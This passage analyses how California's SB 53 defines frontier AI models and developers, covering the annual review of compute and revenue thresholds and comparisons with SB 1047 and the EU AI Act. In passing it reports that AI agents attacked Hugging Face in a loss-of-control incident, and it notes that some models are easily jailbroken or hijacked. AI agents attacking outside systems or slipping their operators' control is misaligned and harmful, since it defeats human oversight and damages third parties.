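The draft also gave the Attorney General more power to narrow the definition than to widen it. The updated definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required a prompt report to the Legislature with a proposal. Only a new law could add those developers to the definition. The Attorney General could therefore have raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 by regulation,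 but lowering it to 10^25 would probably have needed legislation, because by 2027 a developer training at that scale is likely to be far behind the frontier.

The business groups objected to giving the Attorney General, who they said lacked expertise in the subject, "unfettered or unchecked authority" over the law's scope. They also complained that because the power was tied to the size of developers, the Attorney General could not respond to evidence that a small company's model was dangerous. This second complaint supports a broader power, which is in tension with the first. As one alternative, they suggested that a yearly review by a legislative oversight committee might keep the definition more adaptable.

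Wiener amended the bill on 5 September. The second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists the loss of the Attorney General's power among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The main changes to scope and enforcement were these:

| | After the July amendments | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the definitions | The Attorney General, within limits, or the Legislature | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
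| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, with exclusions for those that pose no material catastrophic risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Developers above 10^26 but below the revenue limit | Not covered | Covered by basic duties |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

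Wiener also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, attributed the amendments to negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. Neither he nor Wiener gave a separate reason for dropping the Attorney General's power. The change looks like one of several concessions made together, and the new arrangement is fairly close to the legislative review the business groups had suggested.

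Only one change in the table, in the fourth row, widened coverage. In July, the bill exempted developers with revenue below $100 million altogether. The final Act requires low-revenue companies that train a model above 10^26 operations to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents.

The change in the third row makes the compute threshold more important than it was in the July draft. That draft could also cover a large developer's smaller models, so raising the threshold would have mattered only if it exempted the whole company. Under the Act, raising it can exempt individual models even when their developer remains covered.

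### Whom the Act covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, defines three nested terms. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

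The compute total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer. Under SB 1047, the same addition would not have produced a covered model.

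The Act is less clear about fine-tuning by a second company. If the original run counts, the model's total is still 1.2 × 10^26. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and the first company used 9 × 10^25 and the second 3 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish anything about it. The business groups asked legislators to specify who is responsible for modified models, but the Act still doesn't do so clearly.

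The definition also doesn't mention synthetic data or the "parent" model used in distillation, both of which the European Commission addresses in its guidelines. A developer near the 10^26 threshold has to decide for itself whether generating training data was part of the "training run".

### What the department has to do

The review clause, section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature "whether and how" to update the three definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. It must report every year, but it may recommend leaving the definitions unchanged.

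The recommendations must aim to keep the definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. Each definition also has its own aim:

| Definition | Present test | Aim of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | To cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | Has trained such a model, or begun to, with enough compute of its own | To cover developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
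| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | To cover well-resourced frontier developers |

The second aim matters because a company that once trained a frontier model may no longer be at the frontier, and the present test has no time limit. A company that trained a 10^26 model in 2025 and then stopped training large models remains a frontier developer for as long as the threshold stays at 10^26. The department could recommend a cut-off date or a test based on the company's recent models.

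These aims differ from the standard in SB 1047, under which the definition had to apply to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The Department of Technology has to assess how advanced a model is compared with others, rather than how dangerous it is.

#### The five considerations

The first of five things the department must take into account is similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance on catastrophic risk. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department's recommendation "shall align" with it as far as the purposes of the Act allow. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27, the department would have to recommend the same number unless it found a conflict with those purposes. It could more easily depart from a federal threshold of 10^24, because one of the stated purposes is to avoid burdening smaller companies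 behind the frontier. The department has to consider federal guidance and international standards but doesn't have to align with them.

The second consideration is input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, a list that Wiener carried over from SB 1047.

The other three concern how well a definition works in practice. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that they will be covered, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These three closely follow the criteria of the working group, which had compared thresholds by "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability".

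Training compute does well on all three considerations, so they favour changing the number over replacing the metric. A capability test and a formula tied to the largest known run both do badly on the first. A company can easily determine its own revenue, because the test uses the previous calendar year, but outsiders may find it hard to verify a private company's revenue.

Committee staff nevertheless expected that the department could recommend definitions based on capabilities or "other relevant factors". The text supports this reading, because the three practical considerations are aims and the Act requires earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible". The department could recommend a compute threshold as a first filter and a capability test for models above it, which would follow the working group's advice not to use compute alone.

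The list omits the compute used to train models found to be dangerous, although SB 1047 listed that evidence first. The department may still consider it, because the department must assess developments relevant to the Act's purposes, which include alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems.

### Why "frontier" points towards a higher number

Both committee staff analyses of SB 53 explain that the frontier models "at any given point in time" are generally those that need the most computing resources to train. As the largest training runs grow, a model trained with 10^26 operations falls further behind them, and a definition that includes it becomes less suited to the aim of covering frontier models. Heim and Koessler draw the same conclusion from the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

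The July draft contained a finding, absent from the Act, that 10^26 "captures the current frontier". That was a reasonable description in mid-2025, when Epoch AI's largest estimate of training compute, for Grok 4, was five times that number. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, 10^26 operations will be a twenty-fifth of the largest run by mid-2026 and less than a hundredth by mid-2027.

How far the threshold should rise depends on how wide the frontier is, which the Act does not define. The table starts from Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025 and assumes fivefold growth each year.

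| A model is at the frontier if its compute is | Matching threshold, January 2027 | Matching threshold, January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 5.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| At least a fiftieth | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| At least a hundredth | 5.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The department therefore has wide discretion in its first report. If it defined the frontier broadly, it could defend keeping the threshold at 10^26 or even lowering it modestly. No single number would stay defensible for long, though, because under any fixed definition of the frontier the matching threshold rises fivefold every year.

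Better training methods don't by themselves justify lowering SB 53's threshold, just as they don't under the European Commission's reading of its own. The law's aim would justify a lower number only if the leading models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, for instance because developers had moved most of their computation from training to answering questions.

Committee staff gave a reason for flexibility that would support lowering the threshold. They wrote that as training becomes more efficient, the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall. They had used almost the same words in July about the Attorney General's power. But in both versions, legislators tied the update to the frontier and not to a level of harm. If a small company learned to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the department could tell the Legislature, but it could hardly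 recommend calling that model a frontier model unless it also matched the leading models.

### What a recommendation lacks

The 10^26 threshold is written into the statute, so a recommendation cannot change it. The Legislature would have to pass a bill, which the Governor could sign or let become law unsigned, and a veto would take a two-thirds vote of each house to override. Until a bill becomes law, the old number applies, even if the department has recommended a new one several years in a row. Under SB 1047, an agency would have written binding regulations instead.

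The Act does not require legislators to hold a hearing on the report, vote on it or explain why they ignored it. They can also choose a different threshold, or change the definitions without waiting for a report. This gives them more freedom than an agency would have had. For example, they could cut the threshold to 10^25 at any time, which the July draft would probably have prevented the Attorney General from doing alone.

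Some records of SB 53 describe a power to adjust its scope that the Act does not contain. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written after the September amendments, staff correctly list the department's task as making recommendations. But they also reprint an old statement from Wiener's office and a letter from supporters that both credit the Attorney General with power to adjust the scope. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* also describes that power, accurately for the July draft.

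Under the enacted text, neither the Attorney General nor the Department of Technology can update the definitions. The review clause requires the department to "make recommendations" and submit a report, so committee staff call its role "advisory authority". Legislators chose to delegate more power in the section on incident reporting, where they allowed the state's Office of Emergency Services to "adopt regulations" recognising equivalent federal rules.

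Legislation also takes time. SB 53 took effect about a year after Wiener introduced it. At the same pace, a threshold recommended in January 2027 would apply from January 2028. If it had been chosen to suit the frontier of early 2027, it would already be out of date. The department could allow for this by recommending a higher threshold or a schedule of increases, and legislators could put either into a bill.

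Lawmakers could also act faster by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law but needs two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed to the final version by 29 to 8. Majorities of that size would be enough. But changing the threshold would reopen the bargain of September 2025, and each side would have a reason to ask for something in return.

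### The $500 million limit

The $500 million revenue limit is not indexed to inflation, whereas the cost floor in SB 1047 would have risen with consumer prices each year. At 3 per cent inflation, the limit would have to reach about $580 million after five years and $672 million after ten to keep its original value. Because it is fixed, somewhat smaller companies will face the heavier duties over time, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and sending summaries of internal risk assessments to the state.

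The effect is small for AI companies. A company whose revenue doubles every year goes from $500 million to $580 million in less than three months. Growth in the industry's revenue will push far more companies over the threshold than inflation will, and indexing would not prevent that.

This definition is meant to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers, an aim that could support either narrowing or widening it. If a frontier training run comes to cost billions of dollars, a company with revenue of $500 million may no longer seem well-resourced, which would be a reason to raise the limit. But revenue is a poor measure of resources. A start-up with no sales is below the limit even if it has raised several billion dollars from investors. The department could recommend widening coverage by adding a test based on funding or spending.

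The working group's report warned against thresholds of this kind, which are based on general properties of the developer, because small entities such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. The business groups quoted this warning in September to oppose SB 53. It has less force against the final Act than against the July version, because a company below the revenue limit still has the basic duties if it trains a frontier model. It remains a fair criticism of limiting the heavier duties to companies above that limit, since low revenue does not make a developer's model safer.

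### Smaller developers and models behind the frontier

Legislators wrote in the Act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. In another finding, they explained that the present law is meant to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

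The findings fit the aims in the review clause. The definitions are supposed to follow the frontier upwards, and any danger from models they no longer cover is left to a separate law. This plan is coherent if someone notices the danger in time. The July draft gave that task to the Attorney General, who would have had to report promptly on such risks and propose a way to manage them. When legislators removed the power to make regulations, they also removed this duty, and they did not give it to the Department of Technology.

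The department could take up the subject anyway, since the finding on smaller companies arguably makes it relevant to the Act's purposes. But the Act's reporting system would give it little evidence. The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services, but only encourages them to report incidents involving other foundation models. Each increase in the threshold would make reporting voluntary for more models, and the state would learn less about them.

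## California's first review of the definitions, in 2026

The California Department of Technology accepted public input for its first report until the end of May 2026. Its online form had a section for each of the three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) and space for other comments. Anyone could fill it in, for an organisation or as an individual. The department also announced information sessions, but only on how to submit input.

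The department said it would review only input that arrived through the form before 1 June, seven months before its report is due. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will grow about 2.6-fold in those seven months. The form also closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The department can still consider both the growth and the attack, because it has to assess recent evidence.

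The department asked people not to send confidential or proprietary information and reserved the right to publish every response with the submitter's name. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore couldn't disclose the figure through the form. This is a gap because the department has to decide what counts as the frontier, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute the largest training runs used.

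The state's register of agency reports lists the department's report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, as due on 1 January 2027. On 7 August 2026 the entry had no filing date, title or link. No report appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the department's recommendations are still unknown.

### Positions outside the review

No submissions to the review appear to be public. The department had posted none by mid-May, when the form was still open. Several organisations and lawyers have commented on the definitions elsewhere, but their comments are only a rough guide to what developers, trade associations and civil society groups may have told the department.

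The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, calls for regular updates. It argues that a fixed threshold will miss powerful new models trained with less compute, while still covering older, less efficient ones. It says algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025 would take about 5 × 10^25 operations in January 2027.

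Changing the compute threshold can't both cover the efficient new models and exempt the old ones. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 operations would cover the efficient models but also more of the old ones, while raising it would exempt the old models but miss more of the efficient ones. Only a different measure, such as a capability test, could do both, and the Reason Foundation doesn't propose one. It wants states to follow the same national and international standards so that developers don't face a different definition in each state.

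This wish for consistency is also an argument for keeping the threshold at 10^26 for now. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, and New York's also uses 10^26. If only California raised its threshold, New York's law could still cover a model that California's no longer did.

An earlier article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives reasons to worry about models below the threshold. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were not among them, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More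 efficient training could also produce more capable and riskier models below 10^26. These are good reasons to regulate some smaller models, but the department's task is to define the frontier, and being easy to hijack doesn't show that a model is near it.

Law firms have told their clients to expect different things. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the annual review as an answer to "scope creep", the growing number of developers whose models cross a fixed threshold, which implies that the threshold would rise. A July note in the National Law Review, *California’s SB 53* (2026), predicts that the definitions "will likely expand over time" and advises companies to keep checking whether they are covered. That advice is sound even if the department recommends a higher threshold, because more developers will keep crossing the current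 one until the Legislature acts.

In their April 2025 comments to the Governor's working group, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) supported using different criteria for different policies because models and their risks vary so much. SB 53 does this only to a limited extent. It applies a revenue test to the heavier duties but uses the same compute threshold for all its duties on frontier models. The department could, for example, recommend separate definitions for publishing safety information and for reporting incidents. But that would make coverage harder to determine, and the Act directs the department to aim for simpler determinations.

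### Fine-tuned open-weight models

The most concrete proposal concerns open-weight models, whose published parameters other companies can download and adapt. SB 53 counts the compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards a model's total. It's less clear whether a company that only fine-tunes a model can qualify as a frontier developer.

Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that the statute seems to count the compute used to train the original model when another company fine-tunes it. His example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

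Curl worries that leaving out the original compute, by contrast, could let companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which build products on AI models, escape the law by fine-tuning open-weight models. They would then offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

The narrower reading, which excludes the original compute, is more natural because the Act refers to compute that the developer itself has used. A court could still adopt the broader reading, because the technical specifications for a frontier model include the original training run. A company would then meet those specifications by adding a little compute to a model already above the threshold.

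The broader reading is also harder to apply. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither a company adapting the model nor the Attorney General, who enforces the Act, can be sure whether the total exceeds 10^26. Counting another company's undisclosed compute therefore poorly serves the Act's aims of early, simple and verifiable determinations.

The dispute matters only when the original model is close to or above the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tuned one of the DeepSeek models well below 10^26 would not be a frontier developer on either reading. The dispute will affect more companies as developers of open-weight models train larger ones.

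#### Curl's middle course

Curl suggests counting all the compute that went into a model, but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He writes that the Department of Technology can update the definition, but the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and three other companies fine-tune it. None of the three has trained a frontier model of its own.

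| Company and compute added | Only its own compute counts | Original compute also counts | Curl's middle course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company, revenue $10 billion, adds 10^23 | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Coding-tool company, revenue $800 million, adds 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer, if its business counts as AI development |
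| Legal-AI start-up, revenue $50 million, adds 10^24 | Not covered | Frontier developer with basic duties | Frontier developer with basic duties, on the same condition |

The threshold is 10^26 in all three cases, but the law covers none of these companies in the first, all three in the second and probably two in the third. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26 would exempt all three companies under any of these rules, so it wouldn't help the department separate the travel company from the others.

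The middle course fits the department's instructions fairly well, because an updated definition is supposed to cover developers who are "themselves at the frontier". The travel company would also not have to publish a catastrophic-risk framework for a customer-service chatbot. But "substantial" is vague, and a company that sells a coding tool built on someone else's model could argue that it develops software, not AI. Curl accepts that his approach has ambiguities.

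A financial test would be easier to apply. Anthropic proposed one for federal rules in June, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The test would exclude the travel company if it earned little from AI and spent little on it, and include the coding-tool company if most of its revenue came from AI. It would also cover a developer with large research spending but no sales, which SB 53's revenue limit misses. It would not settle whether fine-tuning a very large model counts as training one. Anthropic also has an interest in which test is chosen, since the test would determine which of its competitors face the same rules.

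The European Commission's test would exclude all three companies because none added more than a third of the original compute. The coding-tool company added the most, at one sixth.

#### Distilled models

Distillation raises a similar counting problem, because a small "student" model may come close to the capabilities of its larger "teacher" with far less compute. Curl thinks the department may need to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and the student 2 × 10^25, the student's total would rise from a fifth of the threshold to more than twice it.

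Curl is only partly right to worry that a developer could avoid the law by training a large teacher model and distilling it, because training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but if it kept the teacher for internal use and released only the student, it would not have to publish a report on the model people use. Counting the teacher's compute in the student's total would close this gap. This would be much harder for a student trained on the outputs of another company's model, since the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took.

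### California bills and the Governor's recommendations in 2026

The main California AI safety laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. Newsom signed both on 9 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a compulsory register for AI auditors and a voluntary state credential scheme, but mentions no change to SB 53's definitions. No 2026 bill is known to have amended or tried to amend those definitions. However, Newsom signed dozens of AI bills that month, and one of them could contain a small amendment.

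On 18 September Newsom ordered a separate review of the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes, including a broader definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover a loss of control such as the Hugging Face attack. The broader definition would change what developers have to report, but not which developers the laws cover.

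The recommendations came out on 18 November. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's office lists mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. The announcement does not mention a new compute threshold or revenue limit, but it proposes baseline standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, that would include developers with no model above 10^26, so legislators could widen the state's rules a great deal without changing the definition of a frontier model.

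It's unclear whether the group meant to go that far. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes one of the proposals, a duty to show that models can be shut down in an emergency, as applying to developers of large AI systems. The group also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This would give the state a new measure of developers' activity without adding a test for which developers SB 53 covers.

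Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, so the department's report should reach them early in the session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", and a bill on those subjects could also update the definitions. Voters have elected Senator Wiener to Congress, so he won't be in the legislature to write it.

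### Federal definitions

The department's duty to align with a federal definition probably won't affect its first report, because no federal law or regulation appears to contain such a definition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, was still in the House of Representatives in August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. In September, Random Lengths News wrote that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

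A federal definition before the January deadline is unlikely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was not yet clear what the Democrats would do about AI. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

The department may have to account for a federal definition in a later report. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. If Congress adopted the coverage test from Anthropic's June framework, the department would have to recommend something similar, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allowed, and might have to replace the limit on total revenue with limits on AI revenue and research spending. The draft would also override some state laws on risk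 disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so California could have a definition that matched the federal one but fewer state duties that relied on it.

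## The three designs under the same four scenarios

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so comparing it with the two laws in force requires assuming that he had signed it and that its agency and Board had started work on time.

| | EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | The Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
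| Does the result bind developers? | Yes | Yes | Only once the Legislature passes a bill |
| Schedule | None, only "when necessary" | Regulations by 1 January 2027, then yearly | Report by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| Stated aim | To reflect the state of the art | To cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm | To cover models and developers at the frontier |
| Limits on direction | None in the text, but the Commission cannot alter essential elements | None on the compute number, but the $100 million cost floor blocks most widening | None on the Legislature, but the aim steers the department towards a higher number |
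| If nobody acts | 10^25 stays | 10^26 stays, and the cost floor rises with inflation | 10^26 and the $500 million revenue limit stay |

### The largest training run grows tenfold

A tenfold increase from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take the largest training run to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, that would take about 17 months. If each regulator then wanted to cover only models trained with at least a tenth of that compute, it would need a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission would have to raise its current threshold fiftyfold and California fivefold.

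The Commission would need six to nine months to consult national experts, adopt a delegated act and wait out the objection period in Article 97 of the AI Act. SB 1047's agency would need about eight months: perhaps three months to draft a regulation, 45 days for public comment, two months to answer the comments and win the Board's approval, and six weeks for legal review. Under SB 53, the department would recommend a new number and the Legislature would have to pass a bill.

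The largest run keeps growing during these steps, so a threshold of 5 × 10^26 is already too low when it takes effect:

| Route | Assumed time | Largest run by then | Threshold as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, urgency bill | 3 months | 7.5 × 10^27 | 1/15 |
| EU, no extension | 6 months | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1/22 |
| SB 1047, regulation | 8 months | 1.5 × 10^28 | 1/29 |
| EU, with extension | 9 months | 1.7 × 10^28 | 1/33 |
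| SB 53, ordinary bill | 12 months | 2.5 × 10^28 | 1/50 |
| SB 53, ordinary bill after a year's wait for the next report | 24 months | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1/250 |

SB 53 has the fastest route if two thirds of each house agree that the matter is urgent, and the slowest if they don't. Legislators may not consider a request to relieve AI developers of duties urgent.

The Commission and the Department of Technology could both easily use their stated aims to justify the increase. SB 1047's agency would find it hardest, because it would have to show that models between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations pose no significant risk of critical harm, and the existence of larger models doesn't show that. The cost floor would raise the effective threshold slightly without any agency action. If $100 million bought 7 × 10^25 operations at the start, it would buy about 1.2 × 10^26 after 17 months, still far short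 of 5 × 10^26.

### A dangerous capability appears in a small model

Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations turns out to give real help with a biological attack. At $2 per chip-hour, training it cost about $4 million.

The Commission could cut its threshold to 2 × 10^24, but this would take about six months and would also cover every other general-purpose model trained with that much compute. Designating the one model would be better. The Commission would gather evidence, apply the Annex XIII criteria and inform the provider, which might take one to three months if the evidence were already good. This timing is a guess because no designation is publicly known. The provider could argue that a model with one dangerous skill is not equivalent to the most advanced models. If the model could only do biology, it might not be a general-purpose model at all, so the Commission couldn't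 designate it.

Under SB 1047, the agency could not have covered a model that cost $4 million to train, however far it lowered the compute threshold. It might still have heard about the danger from an employee. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers of covered models from preventing employees from warning the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one the bill did not cover. But employees of a company with no covered model would not have had this protection, and a company that spends $4 million on training may well have no covered model.

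Only the Legislature could bring the small model under either California law. An urgency bill might take three months and an ordinary one about a year. SB 53's drafters anticipated such a law in the bill's findings, but that doesn't shorten the procedure.

President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with part of this problem by setting a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047's agency could not have added such a threshold, because it controlled only the numbers for initial training and fine-tuning. The Department of Technology could recommend one, but it would have to solve a practical difficulty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that outsiders may be unable to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

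### Nobody acts for three years

Coverage would keep widening without any decision. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, though the laws do not cover all of them. SB 1047 would cover fewer than 81, because as compute gets cheaper, a model needs more of it to reach the cost floor.

Only SB 1047's agency would clearly have broken the law, by missing three fixed deadlines. The Commission could say it had not found a change necessary. Under SB 53, the department could deliver every report on time and the Legislature could legally ignore them all.

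The neglect would still be visible in the reports. California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date every January with no end date, so anyone can see whether the department has filed. The Commission has no comparable duty to report on its threshold.

In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second, a threshold that ordinary computers soon passed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the Clinton administration had to raise the number repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers. These increases kept the threshold usable for a time, but eventually the measure itself became obsolete. It no longer identified the right machines, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years.

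SB 1047 would have been the most exposed to this second kind of failure, because its agency could change the numbers but not the measure. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to its threshold, and California's department can recommend a different measure.

### A regulator wants to cover many more developers

If officials wanted much wider coverage without asking legislators for it, the Commission would have the most options. It could cut the threshold to 10^24 FLOP or lower by delegated act in about six months. Around the time about 30 models exceeded 10^25, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* put the number above 10^23 at more than 200. A cut that deep would probably fail in court or meet an objection from Parliament or the Council, but a smaller one might survive.

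The Commission could also rewrite its guidelines, perhaps in a month or two, to count the compute used to train a distilled model's parent. Providers could still challenge that reading when the Commission enforced it.

SB 1047's agency would have had far less freedom to widen coverage, because the cost floor would have allowed only a slight expansion for newly trained models. The agency also could not have replaced a developer's reasonable estimate of its training costs with a stricter one. It could more easily have increased the burden on developers already covered, because it would also have had to issue binding audit rules every year.

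Under SB 53, neither the department nor the Attorney General can widen the definitions. The Attorney General could try to enforce the Act against companies that fine-tune other companies' large models by arguing that the original compute counts towards their total. A single case could take a year or more, and a court would probably prefer the narrower reading.

All these officials could widen coverage with less risk to themselves by leaving the threshold unchanged. As training runs grow, new developers cross it each month, and no official has to defend a decision to change it.

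### The case for an agency

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes the usual argument for delegating the power, which is that a bill can fail at more stages than a regulation, and that an agency can employ specialists and amend its own rules more often. Heim and Koessler think officials should check whether a threshold needs changing at least every couple of months, a schedule that a legislature could hardly keep.

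Agencies have not always been faster than legislators. The Commission does not appear to have used its power since receiving it in August 2024, while EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in about eight months. The Star's *EU countries agree to adopt stricter AI rules 16 months later* (2026) reported in mid-March that member states had settled their position but still had to reach a deal with Parliament, so the remaining steps took less than five months.

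US federal agencies are not reliably quick either. They usually need several months to several years to take a rule through public comment, though they can skip steps for "good cause". In October 2023, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau waived the normal 30-day waiting period for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Agencies can evidently move fast when they see an emergency, but they rarely see a threshold that gradually becomes outdated as an emergency.

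*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States that found federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. All the agencies surveyed reported that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies have an interest in praising their own reviews, but the finding about intervals is plausible, and it favours the annual schedules in the two Californian texts over the Commission's open-ended duty.

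#### Overreach

Opponents fear that an agency will use a definition to enlarge its own remit. An American dispute over electric motors shows how this can happen. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which the department defined in 2010 as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so the standards still covered the larger motors.

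Arnold and Bernardo list overreach as one of three barriers to updating, along with surprise for companies and a lack of expertise in state agencies. They would reduce overreach by writing the purpose of updates into the law, for instance by limiting updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain and models that materially increase a named harm. Predictable reviews would limit surprise, and money and outside experts would help with the lack of expertise. But they wrongly cite the final SB 1047 as a bill with no updating mechanism beyond inflation, since the enrolled text required new compute regulations every year.

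SB 1047's rigid cost floor would have stopped the agency from extending the law to start-ups, as intended, but also from covering the dangerous $4 million model. A purpose clause like the one Arnold and Bernardo suggest would have let the agency cover that model once it had evidence of the harm. But the clause would have given start-ups less certainty, because a court would have had to decide how much evidence was enough.

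#### Whether legislators can still delegate

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) argues that American legislators now have to settle definitions themselves because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the rule that federal courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Today the judges in the motors case would decide for themselves which definition better fitted the statute.

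Aspen Digital goes too far when it concludes that Congress can no longer give agencies this responsibility. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency can still define a term when Congress explicitly tells it to. The Energy Department had no such instruction for its motors. An explicit power to change a compute threshold would probably survive a court challenge, although it might not let an agency switch to another measure if compute stopped being a good one. *Loper Bright* concerns federal courts and federal statutes, so it doesn't restrict the Commission or determine how much a California agency may do.

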